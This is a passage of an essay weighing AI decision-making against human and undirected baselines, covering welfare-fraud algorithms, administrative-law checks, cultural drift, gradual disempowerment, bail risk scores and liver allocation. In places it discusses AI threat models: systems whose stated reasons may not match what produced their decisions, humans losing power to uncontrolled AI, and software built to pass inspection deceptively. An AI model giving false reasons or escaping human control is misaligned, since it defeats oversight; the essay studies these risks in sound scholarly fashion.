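Neither scandal shows how a carefully built model compares with the officials it would assist or replace, and much of the published criticism doesn't either. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty International's finding that 90% of the cases opened because of one Danish welfare algorithm involved no fraud. But if 95% of the cases that officials opened by hand also involved no fraud, the algorithm would have spared some innocent people an investigation.

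Rotterdam provides a better comparison. It was the only one of dozens of cities willing to share the code of its welfare risk model with Lighthouse Reports (2023), whose journalists also obtained the model itself and analyzed it. Its inputs included the length of a person's last relationship and whether they played sports. Signs that a caseworker might have read as vulnerability were treated as grounds for suspicion. The model still did little better than random selection, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account.

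Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes, and Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun evaluated the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that an official should investigate. The designers trained it on past investigations but left out nationality, gender and age. The first version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, so the designers gave some training cases more weight to correct this. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications, alongside its caseworkers. The city abandoned the model, which now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

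The Smart Check trial compared a model with the actual officials on live cases, as Coglianese and Lai recommend. The model failed step (3)'s requirement that AI do at least as well as the officials, and the tests on past data had not revealed the new bias. However, a short trial in one city cannot settle whether AI belongs in welfare offices. Smart Check was also an older type of system than today's language models, which can read a claimant's letters as well as her data.

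### Organizing against a category

The same formula wronged all of Robodebt's victims, so one legal argument could cancel hundreds of thousands of debts. People picked out by a risk model lack that advantage, and Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, explain why such advantages may become rarer. Bureaucracies and machine-learning systems both sort people into categories. When people know which category an official has put them in, they can find others in the same position, dispute the category's boundaries and sometimes force officials to redraw them. A machine-learning system may sort people by a mixture of weak signals and keep adjusting the groups as new data arrive, so they may never learn that they belong to a group or who else is in it.

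The main example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders openly judged applicants by sex, race, marital status or neighborhood. In redlining, they marked off poor and mostly Black neighborhoods on maps that anyone could read. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores, which were harder to challenge collectively even where racial disparities persisted. Some newer systems use signals as faint as the average charge of an applicant's phone battery, and people who share such a trait seem unlikely to organize around it.

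Official categories are not always easy to fight either. Farrell and Fourcade acknowledge that democratic governments often ignored complaints, especially from marginalized groups. Robodebt used a fixed formula, but the debt notices did not explain it, and a win at the tribunal applied only to the claimant who brought the case. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the model became much easier to oppose once a regulator established that it used nationality, a category everyone understands. People need a classification to be public and to stay the same long enough for them to contest it. A fixed, published system like the one suggested for the city's rents would meet both conditions, but the agency would have to give up some of the continual adjustment that makes machine learning attractive.

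### What administrative law offers

Legislatures were delegating decisions to powerful and poorly understood deciders long before AI. They create agencies because they lack the expertise to do the work themselves, and then struggle to tell whether an agency is doing what they wanted. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that delegating to AI raises the same two problems: whoever delegates knows less than the AI, and the AI's aims may diverge from theirs. This divergence is similar to what McCubbins, Noll and Weingast called drift. Caputo focuses mainly on AI systems that help govern other AI, for instance by setting the level of risk at which a company must fully evaluate a model, but the remedies he takes from American administrative law would also suit AI used in a benefits office.

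Some of them limit what an agency may decide. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" and must be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might likewise need rules designed by humans or under their close supervision. A legislature could, for example, let an AI calculate benefits but allow only humans to make accusations of fraud.

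Other remedies concern procedure. A judge may be unable to tell whether an agency has chosen the right limit for a pollutant, but she can check whether it gave reasons and considered all the evidence. American courts call a demanding version of this "hard look" review. The agency must also give the reasons it actually acted on, rather than plausible ones it thought of later. Before making a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and respond to comments, often from people with local knowledge it lacks. McCubbins and his colleagues argued that such procedures also alert the people who would lose from drift early enough for them to complain to legislators.

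The demand for true reasons is the hardest for AI to meet, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its decision. Caputo, who calls his analysis preliminary, hopes that research into models' inner workings and monitoring of their written reasoning could eventually give better assurance than people get from human agencies. An auditor can also run a simpler test that would not work on a caseworker, who would remember the file. The auditor gives the system the same file a thousand times, changing only the claimant's nationality. If the decisions change with it, nationality affected them, whatever reasons the system gave.

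Even good procedures depend on what reviewers can find out. In 2017 the Ombudsman pressed officials for any earlier advice on whether the scheme needed a change in the law. They gave him the lawyers' 2014 warning but told him that the scheme had changed since then. The Royal Commission found that this was untrue. The Ombudsman's report that April concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, and ministers cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

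### Reasons, appeals and audits in the baseline

Step (4) of the baseline argument is that people accept the processes AI would replace. The bureaucracy they accept is one they can challenge. The United States passed its Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, after a long fight over the new agencies' powers. Australia created a general appeals tribunal and a national ombudsman in the 1970s. A claimant who puts up with a caseworker's authority can ask for reasons, appeal to someone outside the department and complain to an investigator. An AI without these safeguards isn't comparable to the office she has accepted, even if its first decisions are just as good.

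Governments are still adding checks on automated decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments give people affected by these decisions a clear way to seek review, explain the systems in plain language, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also called for a body to audit automated decisions, better ways for frontline staff to report problems, and publication of important tribunal rulings. The Australian government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. The Dutch government now lists algorithms in a public register. Its entry for the algorithm used in compensating parents after the childcare benefits scandal describes checks for discrimination and data protection.

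A fair comparison has to judge these safeguards by how they work in practice. Australia had lawyers, a tribunal and an ombudsman throughout Robodebt, and the scheme still ran for four years. In the scheme's 2015 pilots, only about 40% of the people the department wrote to made contact. If 100 people receive wrongful debts and only 40 respond, even a perfect appeals process leaves 60 of the debts standing. An AI system that telephoned the other 60, or told senior officials that tribunal members kept rejecting the same formula, might do better than the human department did.

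Safeguards also cost money. The Australian government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and much of that depended on keeping claimants away from staff. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to answer questions, and the savings never reached the promised level. An agency that budgets for an AI but not for people to hear appeals will make the same mistake.

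## Evolution and cultural drift as the baseline

Step (2) of the baseline argument, the claim that no human would otherwise decide, is most plausible for evolution and cultural drift. Unlike Robodebt's averaging formula, which officials devised, natural selection has no designer. Over the long run of history, people also took up farming, formed states and moved to cities without anyone deciding that humanity should. Ben Garfinkel and Robin Hanson use this claim to question whether humanity has any control over its future to lose.

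### Editing genes or leaving them to selection

The debate over editing human embryos contains a similar argument. Genes change even when scientists leave them alone, because mutation alters them in every generation and selection spreads some of the alterations and removes others. Powell and Buchanan (2014), in *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, call this unintentional genetic modification and compare it with the intentional kind. Opponents of editing often appeal instead to the wisdom of nature. Natural selection produced the eye and the brain, and they doubt that scientists who only half understand these organs can improve on them.

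Powell and Buchanan argue that blind selection works less well than deliberate gene editing. Selection can remove a harmful gene only if the people who carry it die young or have fewer children, whereas an editor could remove the gene from an embryo without anyone dying. Selection also hardly affects a gene that causes dementia at seventy, because by then its carriers have had their children. Locke (2020), in *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing*, counts a dozen such deficiencies of selection in Powell and Buchanan's account. He picks out two as significant: bodies have many poorly designed features, and selection favors survival over the best result.

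One of Locke's replies to the charge that gene editors are "playing God" bears on step (2). Once editing is possible, parents who decline it have also made a decision about their child's genes. The same is true whenever someone could intervene in a blind process and chooses not to. This puts the two options on an equal footing, as the baseline argument requires, but it also makes people responsible for whichever they choose. A government that can choose between an AI and a blind process can't excuse the result by saying that nobody decided it.

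In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) had earlier conceded more to the opponents of enhancement. They note a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, although repairing a body should be easier than improving a healthy one. They therefore ask anyone who proposes an enhancement why, if it would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge and describe three kinds of good answer.

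One good answer is that the tradeoffs have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but many people today could easily eat a little more. The birth canal also limited the size of a newborn's head, and caesarean births have partly removed that limit. Another good answer is that people want things that selection doesn't favor. A change that made people happier but less fertile might be an improvement by their standards, but selection would still have removed it. The third answer is that people have tools and materials that evolution lacked, such as the titanium used in artificial hips.

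A drug that lets people sleep less is harder to defend. People who took it could eat more to replace the energy that sleep saves, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, so the drug might do damage nobody has thought to look for.

Powell and Buchanan think this kind of reasoning relies too heavily on evolution. *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011), their journal article, criticizes a then-recent attempt to base caution on the evolutionary history of traits, a description that fits Bostrom and Sandberg's method. They argue that selection shapes traits less thoroughly than such methods assume, and that the reason a trait once spread can be a misleading guide to what will happen if someone changes it now. They recommend looking instead at the causal relationships in an organism's development. But they also find some truth in appeals to the wisdom of nature, and want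 rules of caution for deliberate changes. Both pairs of authors think people can sometimes do better than selection, but they disagree about where to look for hidden drawbacks.

Bostrom and Sandberg's question also applies to customs that nobody designed. Suppose a farming village leaves each field empty one year in three, and an AI with authority over planting wants to sow every field every year. Their question would be why the village doesn't do this already. Perhaps fertilizer used to be too expensive, or the custom survived because it gave a powerful family somewhere to graze its sheep, or nobody could test the soil. Any of these would be a reason to think the AI might be right. If nobody can find such a reason, the AI may have missed something, such as a pest that starves during the empty year. Comparing only the predicted yields would ignore the fact that the custom has lasted through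 many harvests, while the AI's plan is untested.

### Changes that no generation chose

Garfinkel applies step (2) to the whole of history. Ten thousand years ago, nobody decided that farming would displace hunting and gathering, or that slavery, more disease and stricter hierarchies would follow. Nobody chose the modern world either, or really understood it as it emerged. Garfinkel thinks that no generation can choose the future under strong competition or a lot of random drift.

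Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains how competition could spread farming whether or not people wanted it. Farming gets more food from the same land, so a valley that can feed 100 hunter-gatherers might feed 1,000 farmers (invented figures). When growing populations fight over land, the farmers outnumber their opponents ten to one and will usually win, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers. The losers have to leave, die or start farming. Each band can decide whether to farm, but a band that refuses is likely to lose its land to one that farms, so its decision makes little difference to how people across the continent end up living. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because humanity never chose it.

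People have still had a lasting influence on some things, such as political constitutions and the world religions, which Assadi mentions. One reader of Garfinkel's post pointed out that vegetarianism has for centuries been much more common in India than in China, including southern China, where the climate and crops are more similar to India's. Garfinkel agrees that such differences can matter a great deal and last for over a thousand years, but he thinks technology and economics matter more over longer periods. He guesses that the average society of 10,000 BC and that of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much without technological and economic change. He describes this as an intuitive comparison, and nobody can measure it. But the weak version of the baseline argument, on which humans have less control to lose than critics say, requires only that nobody controlled the overall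 direction of change.

Hanson extends the argument to the future. He makes three assumptions:

- Human culture can take very different forms, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
- Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at a pace that roughly followed technological and economic change.
- Technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

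If all three are true, people's descendants will soon have values very different from those of people alive today. Hanson calls such descendants "unaligned", the word AI researchers use for systems whose goals differ from the ones people intended. If change came fifty times faster than it does now, someone who lived another 50 years would see 2,500 years' worth of change at today's rate. The "descendants" would then include people she knows, and they might be more powerful than she is. Hanson asks why anyone should fear AI successors so much more than these human ones.

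The third assumption is a forecast, and much of the argument's urgency depends on it. The argument also assumes that people's basic values can change about as far as their technology does. Garfinkel doubts this because he thinks human biology strongly biases people toward certain values. AI systems need not share these biases. Faster cultural change might therefore move humans more quickly through a limited range of values, while AI systems could move outside that range.

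Hanson expects AI systems to stay fairly close to humans, because companies will design them for jobs humans used to do and the same laws and social incentives will restrain them. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks this claim needs more argument. A system can learn to do a human's job without acquiring a human's values, and laws against killing or robbing people may stop working once AI systems hold most of the power needed to enforce them. Carlsmith also suspects that ancient Greeks who thought carefully about today's values would be less horrified than Hanson supposes.

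Another of Hanson's claims counts against step (4), which says that people accept the processes AI would replace. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance. In his view, progress has depended partly on the public's inability to foresee it. If he is right, people have tolerated cultural drift without accepting it, because they never saw clearly what they were tolerating. Someone who objects to an AI-run future after hearing it described might also have objected to industrialization if she had heard it described in advance. Her objections would be consistent, though both may reflect status quo bias.

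### Three ways out of an evolutionary future

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. A future that includes competition is not evolutionary if people chose the competition for a purpose, as when a country lets bakeries compete because it wants better bread. A compromise that leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied also counts as a chosen future if the dominant parties would have accepted it beforehand.

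Competition could produce an evolutionary future in two ways. If technology stops improving, the practices that win at that level of technology might last indefinitely. Competition might also change what people or their successors want, so that even a later generation with the power to choose would choose differently. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves and compete for work. Those that worked harder and wanted little else would become more common. In an extreme case he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, such minds might even stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete.

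Rich countries can currently keep costly practices despite competition, but Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary. Many governments, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and competition has not forced them to stop. Incomes are now far above what people need to survive, and technology changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate such practices. If economic growth reached a limit while populations kept growing, people might again have nothing to spare for what they value.

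Assadi considers three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants overall. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would last for only a small part of the time that Earth will support life. A world government might also become a tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its subjects would have no free country to compare it with.

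Strong coordination could achieve the same thing without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each licensed fisher then moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the good spots. The fishers enforced these rules themselves. Countries also cooperated to limit the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

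States find it harder to trust each other over war and power. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they consider splitting the disputed territory 60 to 40 instead of fighting. The split would make the stronger country even stronger, so it could then demand more, and it can't reliably promise not to. AI systems might help by negotiating or by enforcing treaties that both sides had programmed. But Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write software for an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program looked harmless but could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, which would let a country pretend to disarm.

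A group with a strong defensive advantage could live as it liked without having to agree with anyone else. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands had something like this advantage before farmers had ships that could reach them. Some writers hope that the distances of space will offer similar protection, but Assadi thinks nobody knows whether technology will ultimately favor defense or attack.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three of these are missing, its probability is at least the probability that all three will be missing. The calculation below uses invented figures.

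| What is missing | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| World government | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Strong coordination, if there is no world government | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Strong defensive advantage, if there is neither of the others | 0.6 | 0.294 |

Someone who accepts these figures should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 29%. The probability could be higher, because a world government might exist without restraining competition. Assadi adds that it should be lower if humanity may go extinct, or lose power to uncontrolled AI, before any of this happens. A combined 10% chance of these outcomes would lower 29% to about 26%.

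He wants to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility, not to defend particular numbers. To get the result down to 5% using the same figure for all three ways out, they would have to give each one about a 63% chance, given that the earlier ones had failed.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three are missing. The world today has no single government, countries coordinate poorly on many matters, and few can defend themselves securely, yet many practices survive that put their followers at a competitive disadvantage. Competition might stay this weak for a very long time. If an evolutionary future had only an 80% chance of following when all three were missing, the minimum would fall from 29% to about 24%. That is still too high to ignore, but the 80% is one more figure that nobody knows how to estimate.

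AI could also help humanity avoid an evolutionary future. Assadi points out that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, and they could keep exact copies of their goals. Their operators could reset them if the goals changed. If a group of people gave such systems its own goals and put them in charge, Assadi would count the result as humanity choosing its future. Such an AI would be useful because it did not behave like evolution, so its supporters could not also rely on the claim in step (3) that AI resembles the process it replaces. Its stability would also be dangerous if the group had chosen badly.

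### If drift leads somewhere worthless

If Hanson is right that human values would drift even without AI until they produced a world that present-day people would find worthless, Carlsmith concludes that anyone who cares about the future being good has reason to try to steer human change as well as AI. He treats the drift as a second problem, not as a reason to think AI is nothing special to worry about.

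Hanson could reply that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith thinks this proves very little, because almost everyone is glad to have their own values, however they got them. If people today accidentally created beings who wanted to maximize suffering, those beings would also be glad that nobody had prevented their creation. He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would approve of today's values after hearing all the arguments. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would come to agree that it was wrong, in which case preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If Hanson is right, and the Greeks would still be horrified after careful thought, their example is a poor reason for anyone to refrain from shaping the future.

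People can steer without fixing today's opinions forever, by leaving room for changes they would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith also denies that steering amounts to brainwashing future people. He imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create someone with terrible values. A person who diverts it toward a button that creates someone else has not altered anybody's mind. Carlsmith is still uneasy about deciding what later generations will care about, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem.

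In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith shows that the case for steering the future could also justify distrusting other humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing, because a very powerful system would pursue those values to extremes. One of his examples is a future in which people have wonderful experiences in simulations and no contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with that future, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning they may be as dangerous as a badly designed AI if they ever gain enough power. Someone who applied the reasoning consistently might end up trusting only her present self, since her values could change next year. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He takes it as a sign that the assumptions behind it need more scrutiny, and he thinks many humans would do far better with such power than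 a badly designed AI.

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith separated two reasons why good values might lose to bad ones. One is a failure to coordinate, as in an arms race, where both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons and would benefit from an agreement. The other, which is harder to deal with, is that some values give those who hold them an advantage. For example, suppose two colonies start with equal wealth. One puts everything into growth and grows by 3% a year, while the other also pays for parks and care for its old people, and grows by 2.5%. After 500 years, the first is about 11 times as rich, and the second's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 8%.

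If the first colony wanted to enjoy its wealth eventually, the two could agree to slow down. But Carlsmith worries about what he calls locust-like values, which favor growth and the use of resources for their own sake. A colony with those values would gain nothing from slowing down. Strong coordination could then prevent Assadi's evolutionary future only if everyone else joined together to restrain that colony, which starts to resemble a world government. This frightens Carlsmith because the power to suppress dangerous values could be used for tyranny or could stop all change. He is also unsure how bad a world of unrestrained competition would be, since it would need very intelligent beings, who might be conscious. He still concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition.

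His argument doesn't refute the weak version of the baseline argument, since humans may indeed have controlled very little. It counts more against the strong version, which uses that lack of control to justify giving AI authority. If drift was leading to a terrible outcome, an AI would have to do much better than drift to justify that authority.

### What past drift depended on

Drift has arguably not turned out so badly. Most people alive today are richer, healthier and better educated than nearly all of their ancestors, though nobody planned it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems could not function without people. That explanation should worry anyone who expects drift to keep serving people well under AI.

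Consumer spending is around 70% of US economic output, and pay for labor has stayed around 60% for over a century. Companies sell coffee because people want it and have money, and people have money mostly because companies need their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. People could still receive income from investments or the government, but someone would have to decide to keep paying them.

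States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to educate their citizens and extend political rights. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from wage taxes. A general strike would soon leave it short of money, so it has to take workers' demands seriously. If it instead got 80% from a few AI companies, it could ignore a strike for much longer, even if the constitution and the voting rules stayed the same. Even dictators have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people could refuse orders.

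Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. This limited how long the worst ideologies could last, though it did not prevent them from arising. AI systems that produced ideas and passed them to each other could keep an ideology going after it had harmed or even destroyed its human followers.

Competition could cause these changes without anyone wanting them. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, just as a band that refused to farm lost its land. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might become richer for a while as they lost influence, which would make the loss harder to notice. In a more extreme case, people might be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems could put the same resources to more profitable use. The researchers stress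 that this could happen even if each AI did what its designers intended, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

If they are right, the record of past drift is misleading evidence about the future, because all of it comes from a time when every economy and army ran on human labor. A proponent of AI authority who argues that humanity has managed without anyone in charge is relying on that record while proposing to remove the dependence on human labor that may have produced it.

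Kulveit and colleagues' explanation has limits. Needing people's work gave the powerful a reason to keep workers alive and able to work, and it gave some workers a means of resistance, but it did not ensure good treatment, as the long history of slavery shows. Laws, moral beliefs and organized movements also improved people's lives, and some of these might survive the end of human labor. Nobody has yet observed an economy that does not need human workers, so Kulveit and colleagues can only reason from history about what one would be like. Anyone who assumes that the old pattern will hold lacks the same evidence.

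### Less control and worse outcomes

Garfinkel does not think his point about history makes AI safe, because he distinguishes having less freedom to choose an outcome from getting a worse outcome. People had no real control over the spread of farming and may have none over the spread of AI, but AI could still turn out much worse by the standards of people today than farming did by the standards of hunter-gatherers.

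He also separates control over humanity's long-run future from control over one's own life. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have about as little influence over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had. But a hunter-gatherer could decide where to walk and whom to live with, and the people in the film control far less of their lives than they think. The baseline argument doesn't rebut complaints about losing that personal control. Someone who never had any say over the course of civilization may still have a great deal of say over her work, home and family, and an AI could take that away.

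Garfinkel suggests replacing the general fear of losing control with more specific ones. Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and surroundings. Future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity might miss a rare opportunity to coordinate and take control of its future for the first time. He points out that any of these could happen with AI systems that behave roughly as their users intend. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed because of politics rather than the bomb's design.

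One reader replied to Garfinkel that humanity can lose the potential for control even if it has never had actual control. A citizen who has never voted still loses something when her government abolishes elections. Another reader suggested that AI will take control of the future one way or another, so shaping this transition is humanity's first and last chance to steer. This claim is stronger and, as the reader admitted, less likely to be true. If true, it would make mistakes about AI far more serious than earlier failures to steer.

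How much this potential is worth depends on whether people could ever use it. On the table's invented figures, humanity has at most a 71% chance of avoiding an evolutionary future, so there is a lot to lose. Someone who gave each way of avoiding it only a 5% chance would put the limit at about 14%, and would have less reason to give up other things to protect this potential. Garfinkel adds that missing the opportunity is bad only if the people who took it would choose something better than drift would have produced. A tyrant who fixed his own values in place forever would also have taken control of the future, but the result could be worse than drift.

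These doubts make the potential less valuable but not worthless, and the comparison with farming still fails. Hunter-gatherers could not have held a vote across a continent, so they did not give up that opportunity when farming spread. People today can at least talk to one another across the world, and they have sometimes made and kept global agreements. If they gave AI systems authority that they could never take back, they would give up an opportunity that hunter-gatherers never had.

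## Which baseline fits which domain

The right baseline for a use of AI depends on whether a specific person would otherwise decide, whether people benefit from having nobody choose, whether those affected can escape or reverse the result, and whether the AI would replace the existing process or work within it. These factors differ for bail, donated livers, social media feeds and nuclear weapons. Researchers have measured what happens when an algorithm takes over some of the work in the first three.

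### Bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether to release the person on a promise to return to court or to require cash bail, a deposit paid to go free before trial. Because an individual judge makes each decision, step (2) of the baseline argument is false here. The right baseline is the judges who now make these decisions.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues argued in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) that an algorithm could do much better than those judges. Their data could not directly show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the courts assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 defendants in 100 and a strict one releases 60. The two see similar defendants, so the lenient judge's extra 20 show roughly how some of the people the strict judge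 jailed would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, summarizes the results. In simulations, the algorithm could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, not just more of the riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight, since they often released high-risk people who faced only a minor charge. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, presumably because it followed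 their usual pattern more consistently.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores a defendant's risk from age and eight facts about criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation for release or cash bail. A judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 cases. In the other half, the researchers could compare the judge's unaided decisions with what the PSA would have recommended. A longer 2024 version by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the numbers for that comparison.

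| | PSA recommends release | PSA recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge requires cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The 195 people whom the judge released against the PSA's recommendation are the most informative, because the researchers know what they did next. If a quarter of them were rearrested, the same share as in the whole study, the PSA would have required cash bail from 49 people who were rearrested and 146 who were not. Nobody knows how the 89 people for whom only the judge required cash bail would have behaved if released. Even if none of them would have been rearrested, the PSA would have required needless cash bail from 57 more people than the judge did (146 minus 89), while avoiding 49 releases that ended in a rearrest. If some of the 89 would have been rearrested, the PSA looks worse on both counts.

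The study's calculation uses the same reasoning but allows for chance and for differences between cases. It found that the PSA alone would have required needless cash bail significantly more often than the judge, with no clear difference in the number of releases that ended in a rearrest. The judge was clearly preferable if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as such a release. Below that ratio, the data did not clearly favor either. For violent crime, which was much rarer, the judge was preferable even if a needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad. Seeing the PSA's recommendation made the judge agree with it in about 75% of cases instead of 70%, but did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases.

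The two studies disagree partly because they tested different algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues built a complex machine-learning model, whereas the PSA adds up points for nine facts and uses the same points in every county. The studies also treated strictness differently. Kleinberg and colleagues held either the jailing rate or the crime rate constant, so any gain had to come from jailing different people. The PSA came with a cutoff that reflected local policy, and it recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases in the table, while the judge required it in 25%. Requiring cash bail from so many more people almost certainly means requiring it from more who would have stayed out of trouble. The Wisconsin result therefore partly reflects the cutoff, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that choosing a cutoff is a value judgment, not a factual one.

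The evidence also differs in kind. The 2018 gains come from a simulation that depends on assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and about what judges were trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later analysis of the same data by Ashesh Rambachan, who made weaker assumptions about the judges' aims. He estimated that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide the kinds of cases in which they made those mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether it should decide every case depended on what one wanted bail to achieve.

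A trial in Utah shows how much the choice between an algorithm and judges depends on which judges it would replace. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests in the trial, which also used the PSA. This time the judges were much harsher than the algorithm. When they didn't have its advice, they released only 18% of people without cash bail, and in more than half of all cases they required cash although the PSA recommended release. When they had the advice, they released nearly 24% without cash bail. An official who wanted less cash bail would have reason to prefer the PSA in Utah but the judge in Dane County.

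The Utah judges also had less information. They decided from a paper file, without a hearing, and the file's account of the arrest was usually a paragraph or two by the arresting officer. A defendant there who insists on a human judge doesn't get one who will see and listen to her. A language model could read the same file. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3 on the Wisconsin cases, and it required needless cash bail far more often than the judge did. But they gave this now outdated model only the facts that the PSA uses, so the test is weak evidence of what a current model would do with the whole file.

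Imai and colleagues add that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. Some defendants would stay out of trouble either way, and some would reoffend either way. Bail prevents a crime in some cases and may cause one in others, for example if a defendant who can't pay loses his job. If two defendants have the same score, it cannot show which of them bail would help. This weakness would matter less if judges could tell these groups apart well, but the trials did not test that directly.

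### Donated livers

Until 2018, the United Kingdom's health service offered donated livers to transplant centers according to the donor's zone, and each center chose the patient it thought needed the liver most, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Identifiable clinicians therefore chose among the patients at their own center, but no clinician decided that a patient in one city should wait while a less sick patient in another got a liver. That depended on where donors died, so step (2) is true of the distribution across the country but not of the choice within each center.

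In March 2018 the NHS began to match most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients on a single national list. A statistical formula, the Transplant Benefit Score, ranks the adults on the list by how much longer it estimates each would survive with the particular liver on offer than without a transplant. The aims, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, are to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list.

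Allen and colleagues simulated three ways of ranking patients: by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. The example below uses invented patients and counts only the next five years.

| Patient | Years alive without transplant | Years alive with transplant | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 28 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Man of 62 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
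| Very sick man of 66 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Three impartial rules would each give the liver to a different person. A rule based only on need gives it to the man of 66, who would otherwise die first. A rule based only on results gives it to the woman, who would do best after surgery but can also manage longest without it. The benefit rule gives it to the man of 62.

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that under the new scheme, livers went to older patients instead of younger ones and death rates became more equal across age groups. This is surprising because the scheme is meant to gain as many years of life as possible, and a young person usually has more years to gain. A short time horizon can produce this result. The woman in the example gains only one year within the five that count, but a transplant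 might give her another forty, compared with perhaps fifteen for the man of 62, so she would come first if the score counted whole lifetimes.

A longer horizon is not obviously fairer, because it would favor the young in almost every comparison and depend on predictions about the 2050s that nobody can check today. Older patients could also argue that the more equal death rates corrected an earlier disadvantage. Better data would not settle this disagreement, which is an example of the uncertainty about goals that Cox describes.

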